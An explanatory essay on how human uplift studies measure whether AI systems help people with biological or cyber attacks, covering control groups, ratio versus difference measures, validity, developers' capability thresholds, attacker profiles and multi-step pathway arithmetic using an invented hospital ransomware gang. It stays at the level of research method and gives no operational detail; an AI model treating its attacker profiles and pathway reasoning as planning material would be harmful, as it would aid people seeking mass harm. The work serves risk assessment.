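# Proxy tasks and threat models in human studies of AI misuse uplift

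## What a misuse uplift study measures

A misuse uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people with work resembling an attack. Researchers give the system to only some of the participants. Everyone attempts the same task, such as planning a biological procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, and the researchers compare how the groups did. AI developers and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

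Researchers experiment on people, and not only on models, because a model can hold plenty of dangerous knowledge and still be of little use to anyone. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers put to a model, leave out the person who has to ask for the right thing, notice a wrong answer and do the work. They also leave out what that person could have managed with a search engine. The second omission matters for policy because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out, OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what they would have had anyway.

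### The basic design

The simplest uplift study compares two groups. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), both groups attempted the same complex laboratory procedure, one with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, the other with the internet only. Internet-only access was the control condition, meaning the resources the comparison group was allowed to use. The study was a pilot, too small to yield statistically significant results. Larger studies use the same basic design. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices.

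Researchers assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the keen and computer-literate would tend to choose the AI system, and a better score might reflect their motivation or skill rather than the system's help. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. Any gap beyond that is the effect of access to the AI system. The outcome can be whether the participant finished the task, how many steps they completed, or a mark from an expert grader.

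Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to include a third arm in which the AI system does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a participant worked with the model or merely copied its answer.

The control group in an uplift study can use something other than the internet, and the choice of control determines what the study measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which twenty novices planned how to make a dangerous virus, ten using a pre-launch version of an AI model called Beam and ten using another model, Kimi K3. This comparison can measure what Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 is already available. It cannot show what either model adds to an internet search, because nobody in the analysis worked without AI. The trial therefore does not support the developers' conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. The Kimi group's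 combined score also depended heavily on one participant, who accounted for about 85% of it.

### Two ways to calculate uplift

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated alternative. Write p_AI for the share of the AI group that succeeds and p_control for the share of the control group that does. Uplift as a difference is p_AI − p_control. Uplift as a ratio is p_AI ÷ p_control. Here are both for two invented tasks:

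| Task | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 percentage points | 4.0 |
| Easier | 40% | 43% | 3 percentage points | 1.075 |

The AI system helped equally in the two cases when measured by the difference, but when measured by the ratio, it quadrupled success on the hard task and barely changed it on the easier one. Both descriptions are correct. The difference gives the number of extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts, which is three per hundred in either row. The ratio gives the change relative to the original success rate, so it is the more natural figure for someone asking whether a task that used to stop people is becoming less of a barrier. Neither figure measures how many people would make the attempt, or how many more would try once they heard that it had become easier.

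Medicine has struggled for decades with relative effects reported without absolute ones. A news story can accurately report that eating bacon raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 20% and still leave readers with no idea what the risk is, as Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials followed such advice. Relative effects tend to vary less across populations with different starting risks, but reporting them alone can exaggerate a result when the outcome is rare. This warning applies strongly to misuse studies, where the success rate on hard tasks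 without AI should be close to zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no unit, which they argue allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. The ratio works for success rates and speeds, but not for graders' marks on a scale whose lowest number is arbitrary. On a scale of 1 to 5, a move from 2 to 4 looks like a doubling, but if the same five grades are numbered from 0 to 4, the same improvement is a move from 1 to 3, which looks like a tripling.

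The ratio also fails when nobody in the control group succeeds, because it requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI system has turned an incapable person into a viable threat. That reading is too strong for small groups. If none of ten control participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and another ten people might well include one or two successes.

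Users' starting ability affects how much either figure matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. It therefore recommends a separate uplift figure for each group of users.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to improvement from one model version to the next. The word also suggests a good result for the AI system, though the measured change can be zero or negative. Risk modellers make similar comparisons, but of risk instead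 of performance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the average risk with AI by the average risk without it, whereas the model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing risk from the risk after deployment. Both calculations include estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage would follow, so an experiment on participants supplies at most one of the inputs.

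### From the attack to the score

Ideally a researcher would find a few hundred would-be attackers, give half of them the AI system and count the attacks that succeed. Nobody can do this, because the attacks that most worry governments are illegal and too rare to yield a useful count, and staging one would be unethical even if it were legal. Real attackers also don't volunteer for studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), a RAND interview study of people who run uplift experiments, reports that researchers instead recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

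The researcher studies something observable in place of the attack, which takes several substitutions. A hypothetical worry is that a small criminal gang might use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

| Link in the chain | Choice in the hospital example | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who might attack, with what skills and resources, by what route, to cause what harm | A gang with ordinary computing skills and little money | These are the people whom the AI system would make more dangerous |
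| Pathway: one complete sequence of steps to the harm | Enter through one exposed machine, spread, lock the files | The gang would take this route, with AI or without |
| Proxy task: a safe task whose results stand in for performance on the dangerous one | Reach a marked file on a simulated network | What is hard in the simulation is hard in a hospital |
| Participants | Paid computing students, working for eight hours | Students match the gang in skill, patience and nerve |
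| Score | Number of stages completed | More stages mean a better chance of a real success |
| Claim | "The AI system gives criminals little help" | Everything above, and that the result will hold for later models and users |

The claim holds only if every assumption does. If the gang would take another route, the claim fails even with a perfect simulation of this one and a thousand more students. An error can also bias the result in either direction. A simulation that is harder than a real hospital network could understate the help the gang would get, while one that resembles a textbook exercise could overstate it.

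A careful study's findings are most easily overstated at the last link. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for checking claims, in which a sound claim names the population and task, the kind of AI access, what that access was compared with, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, and the period, and adds that anything wider needs more evidence. In the hospital example, the claim might be "among computing students working for eight hours on this simulated network, access to the AI system raised the average number of completed stages by 0.4, compared with the internet alone", plus the interval. This claim doesn't cover criminals or hospitals, and extending it to them requires an argument about the rest of the chain.

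### Construct, internal and external validity

Methodologists discuss such failures as problems of validity. *Three Faces of Validity* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, introduces the main types of validity with an experiment on whether caffeine after dinner disrupts sleep, in which participants drink 20 ounces of dark roast coffee at 7 p.m. and perhaps sleep badly.

Internal validity is the extent to which the study identifies cause and effect among its own participants: did the coffee spoil their sleep, or did the groups differ in some other way? Construct validity is how far the operations of a study correspond to the thing it claims to measure. The claim concerns caffeine, but 20 ounces of coffee is also a lot of liquid to drink in the evening, and a full bladder wakes people too. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, settings and times,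 say for pensioners, or for students during exams. (The full scheme has a fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, which asks whether the data are plentiful and reliable enough to support the inference.)

Random assignment is the main source of internal validity in an uplift study, but *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) cautions that it doesn't guarantee validity when participants affect one another. This would happen if someone in the AI group passed tips to a friend in the control group.

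Researchers disagree about how to classify the proxy problem. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a matter of external validity, which makes the real attack one more setting to which a result may or may not carry over. Paskov and colleagues treat it as a matter of construct validity, and call the question of whether a measure captures its target "logically prior" to questions about cause. The second classification is better, because it only makes sense to ask where else a score would hold after settling what the score measures. Doubts about external validity can be addressed, at least in principle, by repeating the study with different people or a different model. Repeating the hospital study in ten countries, with soldiers and with retired engineers, would give a very good estimate of how much AI helps people reach a marked file on a simulated network. It would still leave open whether reaching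 that file measures the ability to attack a hospital.

This point concerns the order of the validity types, not their importance. *Principles and Guidelines* treats them as parallel, with no fixed hierarchy. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that a causal claim needs all three, and Schwitzgebel's summary in *New in Print* (2025) likens them to equal legs of a stool. A biased experiment is worthless even with an excellent proxy, and *Principles and Guidelines* calls a sound effect on a poor measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". The standard safeguards of a good trial, such as random assignment, graders who do not know who had AI, and a published analysis plan, protect the causal estimate but do not affect what the score means.

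### What practitioners report

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues are useful because much of the research on uplift is never published, or is published without its methods. The team approached 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies of large language models, and interviewed the 16 who agreed for 30 to 70 minutes each. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, of which nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be released for proprietary or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. Seven studies aimed, at least in part, to estimate worst-case misuse by an attacker, while others covered subjects such as software engineering and medicine.

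Fifteen of the 16 studies were randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, which is small for the effects at issue. A trial of 110 people split evenly between two groups has 55 in each. With the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 420 people per group to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 4%, and about 4,200 per group to distinguish 40% from 43%.

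The first of the paper's nine challenges is measurement. Interviewees found it hard to define an instrument, meaning the task, materials, time limit, rules and scoring that together stand in for real behaviour. This was especially hard for misuse studies, because the action space (all the choices open to an attacker) is wide and the threat model is often under-specified. These problems compound each other. The designer has to rule out most of the choices so that participants' approaches are similar enough to score on a common scheme, but can't decide which ones to rule out when the threat model is vague.

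Expert N, an interviewee working on a cybersecurity study, doubted whether its laboratory environments represented the real cyber world at all: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Interviewees also raised the choice of control condition and participants' uneven skill with AI as issues.

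Paskov and colleagues classify measurement as a familiar problem that language models intensify but standard remedies still largely address. That seems too optimistic for misuse studies, because misuse researchers cannot check their proxies against the real outcome. Researchers in most fields eventually can, for instance by following patients for ten years to see whether a blood test predicted heart attacks. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is a structured judgement, not an objective one.

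The team recruited by snowball sampling, starting from known researchers and asking each interviewee to suggest others, which favours people who know one another. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they reflect experience with the models of that time. The paper mostly attributes views to "experts" or "several experts" without giving a count. Fewer than half of the studies discussed concerned misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although the team repeatedly invited others. Since developers run uplift trials to inform their own release decisions, the interviews miss much of the practical experience. Paskov and colleagues attribute this gap to limits on what company staff may disclose rather than a lack of interest.

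## How threat models specify attackers, and what they leave open

AI developers publish threat models in their safety policies, often in a single sentence. A researcher needs much more detail to recruit participants, set a task and choose a time limit, and has to supply whatever the policy leaves out.

### What a study has to assume about the attacker

In the example of the gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, the gang's skill determines whom the researcher should recruit, and its size determines whether participants should work alone or in teams. Team members can divide the work and catch one another's mistakes, so an AI system that helps a person working alone may add little to a team.

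An attacker's budget can change the task. A gang with a few thousand dollars might buy stolen passwords from another criminal instead of breaking in, and a study of how well AI helps people break in would then test a step that the gang skips. Time matters too, because a system that saves a week of reading would help a gang with two weeks a lot but make almost no difference to one with a year. Access to materials means laboratory equipment and supplies in a biological threat model, and might mean an accomplice on the hospital's staff in this one.

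The gang's aim narrows the choice of pathway. Criminals who want a ransom have to keep the files recoverable, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught, while a saboteur doesn't have to do any of that. The proxy task imitates the steps of the chosen pathway. The scale of harm also affects the task, because shutting down every hospital in a region is a different project from shutting down one clinic. The tools the gang could use without the AI system determine the control condition. If criminals can already rent ready-made ransomware, a control group that has to write its own will make the AI system look more useful than it is.

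A full threat model specifies nine things: skill, group size, money, time, access to materials, aim, pathway, scale of harm, and existing tools. Researchers make assumptions about all nine when they design a study, even if they don't write them down. For example, if they have students work alone for eight hours, they have assumed an attacker who works alone and gives up after eight hours.

### What the published thresholds fix

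The most influential threat models appear in developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company says a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High wording, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains the Critical level for cybersecurity.

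Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework critical capability levels. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the descriptions of attackers in the framework's September 2025 version. Regulators use their own wording in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate governance framework how its practices align with the Code.

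| Threshold | What it fixes | What it leaves to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", alone or in groups; making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it; potentially catastrophic damage | Group size, money, time, materials, existing tools, and how much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic, CB-2, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes; all stages from design to deployment; harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse; comparison with a world limited to the AI of 2023 | Team size, time, materials, and how to tell that a model has replaced a world-leading specialist |
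| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry, from AI Lab Watch | "Novice" users with a basic relevant technical background; known threats; comparison with the tools of 2021 | Group size, money, time, materials, and how much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity, from AI Lab Watch | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Who the attacker is, and what counts as reasonably hardened |
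| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step | Who supplies the "right tools and access", and at what cost |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift, from Zhang | "Low to medium resourced actors" | What sums count as low or medium, and what skills such attackers have |
| EU Code of Practice, weapons and cyber offence | The kind of harm; lower barriers for malicious actors, or greater impact from their attacks | The attacker's skill, money and time, and where acceptable risk ends |

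OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do and barely mention a user. An evaluator can test them by running the model alone, but one who uses human participants has to decide what kind of user those participants represent.

The policies that describe people do not label skill levels consistently. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft, as Zhang quotes it, gives education in the same subjects as an example of a "medium-skilled" attacker. Zhang collected every such description from the policies of twelve developers and found great variation. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all, while the start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. Magic's description is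 far easier to turn into a study because it specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget.

The thresholds also imply different control groups. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A control group with internet access and no chatbot roughly matches that baseline, though search engines now answer many questions with AI summaries. Anthropic's CB-2 comparison would require giving the control group a model from 2023. If the 2023 model helps the control group, a new model will show less uplift under Anthropic's comparison than under OpenAI's.

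The attacker can also change between versions of a policy. In March 2025 Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example, as Zhang quotes it, was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and by July it was a "well-resourced team". Anthropic (2026) says that it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". A researcher who had recruited teams to match April's description would have had to justify using them under July's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so its wording may change as well.

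### Three studies of one phrase

The CB-1 threshold concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Suppose three research teams test whether a model has crossed it, each using a harmless project as the proxy.

| Study | Participants | Task | The model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Engineering graduates with no biology, working alone for two days | Write a plan for the whole project, which experts then grade | AI raises the share of workable plans by at least 10 percentage points |
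| Laboratory | Biology graduates, working alone for eight weeks | Carry out the laboratory part of the project | AI at least doubles the share who finish |
| Team | Groups of four with mixed science degrees, working for a month | Organise the project, including purchases and logistics | AI raises the share of teams that finish by at least 10 percentage points |

All three are defensible under Anthropic's policy. The engineers and the biologists both have the degree it mentions, and it covers both individuals and groups. Creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it takes planning, laboratory work and organisation, so each task represents part of the threat. The policy's wording doesn't define how much help is significant.

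Suppose the model explains documents very well and organises work fairly well, but can do little to help someone with poor manual skills, and that the studies are so large that chance doesn't affect the results. In the planning study, 10% of the control group and 40% of the AI group write a workable plan, so the model crosses the threshold. In the laboratory study, 6% of the control group and 8% of the AI group finish, so it does not. In the team study, the shares are 30% and 45%, so it crosses the threshold again.

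The planning and laboratory studies would reach different conclusions under either pass mark because their participants and tasks differed. The team study's conclusion depends on the pass mark. Its increase from 30% to 45% is 15 percentage points, which meets the mark it used but falls well short of the doubling the other mark requires.

A company that already knows how its model performs could determine a study's conclusion by choosing among these designs. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. It asks them for a strong argument that risk is low. That flexibility is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but it leaves whoever designs the study to write most of the threat model.

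### Fuller descriptions of attackers

Zhang offers a form for evaluators to fill in before they begin. It covers six attributes of the attacker: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and time. Each has four or five tiers. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months. An evaluator who is unsure can enter a range. The form's purpose resembles that of a pre-analysis plan in medicine, which commits researchers to a method before they see the data.

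Zhang bases the tiers for money and time on records of real attacks. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, only about 5% involved less than a day of planning, and half took more than 95 days. An eight-hour study exercise therefore represents few of these attackers, and even an eight-week trial is shorter than most of their preparations. Most of these attacks were neither biological nor AI-assisted, though, and Zhang treats the figures as rough guides. The cyber figures are rougher still, because they record how long intruders stayed in a network undetected (a median of fourteen days) and leave out preparation time.

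Detail matters because a policy could call two attackers "moderately capable" even though each requires a different test. One worked profile is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with little money and several months to spare. Another is a group of five criminals with more money and better AI skills who know little about their target and want a quick profit. Zhang suggests testing the microbiologist's case with trained biologists on planning tasks, because someone who already knows the subject needs little factual help. For the criminals, the better test is whether AI fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

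The profiles also show that the form is hard to fill in consistently. Zhang's microbiologist has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the tier for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure but get the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. If the scheme's inventor has trouble applying it, other evaluators will too, so it would be worth having several of them profile the same attacker independently before anyone relies on the results.

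The form covers only the attacker's capacities. It leaves out their aim, the pathway, the scale of harm and the tools available without AI, so an evaluator could fill in all six rows and still not know what task to set or what to give the control group.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, start from the harmful use and ask whether an AI system can do it at all (plausibility), how well the system does it compared with the alternatives (performance), and whether anyone does it in practice (observed use). Uplift studies belong to the performance stage. The framework covers existing tools well. In cybersecurity, for example, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing an AI system with specialised software, one person using that software, or a large team using it, depending on the threat.

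The last stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework, where investigators look at who is misusing a system, for what, and how often, is the most useful for threat modelling. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. An experiment on participants would not have revealed that the analysts had the wrong attacker and the wrong aim. Observed use is also an incomplete guide, because competent criminals hide what they do.

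The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* builds attacker profiles into its evaluation of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. For each crime, it specifies three attackers: a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual, and an organised group. The team worked through the crimes in several steps with 14 language models, running more than 20,000 evaluations. It scored the responses on actionability, meaning whether a criminal could use the material directly, and on whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search. The team developed the scoring criteria with law-enforcement experts.

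Most responses scored low on actionability (88.5%) and on information access (67.5%). Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of these came from openly downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. AISI concludes that current text models offer limited "operational uplift" for fraud.

The scores do not fully support that conclusion, because no people attempted the tasks, with or without a model, and an organised group may already have better scripts than any the models wrote. One of the published charts also averages across the three kinds of adversary, which hides the differences the profiles were meant to show. The design is still a good way to specify attackers, and researchers could reuse its nine combinations of crime and adversary with human participants.

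### Novices or experts

Most of the argument about whom to model concerns biology. Critics of novice studies say that researchers are recruiting the wrong people. Beginners lack so many skills that they may fail even when an AI system helps at every step. A person with partial training may lack only one or two things, so a good answer to a specific question could be enough for them to succeed. They should also benefit from new models sooner, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. If so, researchers who treat novice success as the warning sign will recognize the risk late.

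Two past attacks give the critics some support. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. The cult's attack also illustrates the specific gap because, as the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the cult had made its weapon but had not worked out where and how to release it. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, says that this operational side is less well understood than laboratory production, the usual subject of evaluations.

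The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. A country of 300 million people would then contain 300 potential attackers, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. For the two groups to pose equal danger, each malicious biologist would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as each malicious novice. That could be true if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but it's a demanding condition, and an AI system that raised novices' chances even slightly would make it harder to meet. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

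The calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both populations and that nobody moves between them, but a determined group can recruit graduates or train its own members. The calculation also leaves out the people the critics worry about most, those with a degree or some laboratory experience, who far outnumber people with doctorates.

Evidence from actual misuse is suggestive but weak. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found five cases of activity that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they meant harm. Working scientists are also the people most likely to ask an AI system advanced biology questions for innocent reasons, so they would make up most of such cases even if every would-be attacker were a novice.

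Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial with 153 novices, agrees that other attackers need studying. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he says the trial directly addressed only one threat model. He thinks we can still learn something about others from it, because AI models that do well on benchmarks in one field tend to do well in the rest. He expects expert studies to be "substantially harder to design and execute", because expert teams are difficult to recruit and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Success is also harder to define when the task is to design something new than when a grader can check a novice's work against an established procedure. The novice trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, so he wants pilots of expert studies to begin now.

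Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. A researcher with three years of lab experience and a professor with twenty are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the professors in one group. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing each person's two results. They have to find two equally difficult tasks and make sure that what people learn from the first doesn't help them with the second.

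The thresholds settle part of the dispute. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, so novices are the right participants for testing it. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a well-funded team with doctorates, and a trial of novices provides almost no evidence about such a team. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the protections attached to CB-1, so another novice trial would change its decisions little, but a good study of expert teams could change them a lot. The difficulties Righetti raises are real, but the critics are right that the next study would be most useful if it tested expert teams.

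### Secrecy and uncertainty

Threat models are vague for two good reasons. A full description of a pathway, including its materials and weak points, would help an attacker, and nobody knows much about the attackers. Goldstein and Sastry say that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to find out, and warn that analysts tend to assume adversaries think as they do.

Researchers who are uncertain about attackers should still state their study's assumptions, because the study has specific participants and a specific deadline. If they don't know whether to worry about a lone attacker with a month or a team with a year, they can say which one they tested, or test both. Either is more useful than a result for "low-skilled actors", a term that each reader interprets differently.

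The danger of publishing detail is a better reason to withhold it, but it applies to only some details. An attacker can't learn how to make a weapon from the participants' training, the size of the teams, the budget, the hours, the control group's tools or the pass mark, so researchers can publish all of these. They can withhold the exact pathway and materials, and give an outside reviewer a dated copy of the full threat model before the study begins so that they can't adjust it after seeing the results. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports with redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Readers of the public version still can't judge whether the withheld pathway was a sensible choice, so the reviewer must know enough about weapons or computer intrusion to judge it for them.

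## Many routes to harm, few that can be tested

The pathway is the hardest part of a threat model to settle, because attackers have far more options than a study can test. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists five kinds of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of acquiring one, and three routes to harm (deliberate release, accident and blackmail), which makes 300 combinations, though some are implausible. Righetti analyses only one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five engineers a virus that starts an epidemic. He says he kept the scope narrow to allow more depth. He suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk, since it mostly leaves out what AI could add for the most skilled attackers.

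### What narrowing removes

Experiments have to cover even fewer pathways to harm than risk estimates do. When Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial, they calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%. Testing three pathways equally well would take about 450 people, each working for 156 hours, and each pathway would need its own materials and success criteria.

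Letting participants choose their own route would not solve the problem. If 150 people split evenly over three routes, each route would have about 25 people per group. The AI system might also influence which route people chose, making the people on a given route no longer comparable between groups. Researchers could compare the two groups as a whole only if they could score every route on the same scale.

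Because researchers choose the route in advance, participants lose choices that an attacker would have. In the hospital example, the gang can search hundreds of hospitals for one with old software, while participants get one simulated network. The study therefore doesn't measure how well an AI system helps find weak targets. A gang that can't get in through an exposed machine can also try another route, but a participant has to keep trying the same one or fail.

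Attackers can also pay for help. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. These rules made sense for a study of AI because they kept other people's advice out of the comparison. But an attacker who could hire an expert might gain less from an AI system than a participant who had nobody to ask.

Finally, attackers can give up or never start. Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and planning an attack, the number of science and engineering graduates who try to make a virus each year would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. This is his judgement, not a measurement, and an uplift trial can't test it because everyone in the trial has already agreed to attempt the task.

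### Steps in sequence

Suppose the gang's attack through an exposed machine has three steps: entering the network, spreading through it, and locking the files. The gang succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 (all the numbers for the gang in this section are invented). If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the probability of completing the attack is the product:

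0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

If an AI system helps only with entry and raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the product becomes 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096, which is 1.6 times as high. Researchers who tested entry alone would get the same ratio, since 0.8 ÷ 0.5 is also 1.6. But they would measure an increase of 30 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the whole attack.

Help with a step that has success probability p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, because no probability can exceed 1. Perfect help with entry would double the gang's chances, and perfect help with locking the files would multiply them by 3.3. If the gang already succeeds at a step nine times in ten, the limit is 1.11. Hard steps therefore leave the most room for uplift, and researchers who test an easy step will find little, however good the AI system is. Even a hard step may show no uplift if it is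 hard because it requires something AI can't supply, such as manual skill.

Gains at separate steps multiply too. An AI system that improved each of three steps by a factor of 1.3 would more than double overall success (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), even though a study of any one step might be too small to detect the improvement.

These calculations assume that success at one step is independent of success at the others, which is often false because people differ in skill. If half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.8, while the rest succeed with probability 0.2, the average for each step is 0.5. Multiplying the averages predicts that 12.5% of gangs will complete the attack, but 26% will, nearly all of them skilled.

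The laboratory trial shows the same pattern. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, describes the probability of completing all three core tasks as the product of the probabilities of completing each one. In the control group, 55% of participants succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a harmless virus. The product of these rates is 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. Part of the gap arises because the trial's rules required participants to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus. The rest is probably because able or persistent people did well at several tasks.

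Dependence between the tasks also limits how much help with one of them can raise overall success. The 1/p rule implies that perfect help with assembling DNA could have multiplied the control group's overall success by 5.6. But unless that help also freed time for the other tasks, only the 12% who produced the virus could have completed all three, so overall success could have risen at most from 6.6% to 12%, a factor of 1.8. These figures are rough because only five people finished all three tasks, but a study designer who applied the 1/p rule would have badly overestimated the importance of assembling DNA.

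Retries complicate the calculation further. If AI doubles the chance of success per attempt from 0.3 to 0.6, someone who can try three times goes from a 66% chance of success to 94%, which is only 1.4 times higher. A study that allows a single attempt can therefore overstate how much AI would help a patient attacker, while one that allows unlimited attempts may find that AI mainly saves time. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer tries. When all the steps share a deadline, retries also make them dependent, because repeating one step leaves less time for the others.

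Skills can also carry over from one step to the next. An AI system that teaches gang members how networks work while helping them break into one may improve their chances of spreading through it. If the system does the first step for them, they may reach the second knowing less than if they had done the first themselves.

### Several routes to the same harm

The gang doesn't have to use an exposed machine. It could bribe an employee or send deceptive emails to the staff. Suppose each pathway has these chances of success from start to finish:

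| Pathway | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed machine | 6% | 6% |
| Bribed employee | 2% | 2% |
| Deceptive emails | 1% | 12% |

Researchers who tested only the exposed machine would find no uplift, however many participants they recruited. Whether AI makes the gang more dangerous depends on how the gang picks its route:

| How the gang picks | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
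| Always uses the exposed machine | 6% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Knows the best route and takes it | 6% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Picks a route at random | 3% | 6.7% | 2.2 |
| Tries all three until one works | 8.8% | 18.9% | 2.2 |

(The last row assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody arrests the gang between them.)

Expert A, one of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, warned against taking no uplift on one pathway to mean no uplift on any. The expert accepted, however, that studies have to "artificially constrain" the pathways to be able to study anything.

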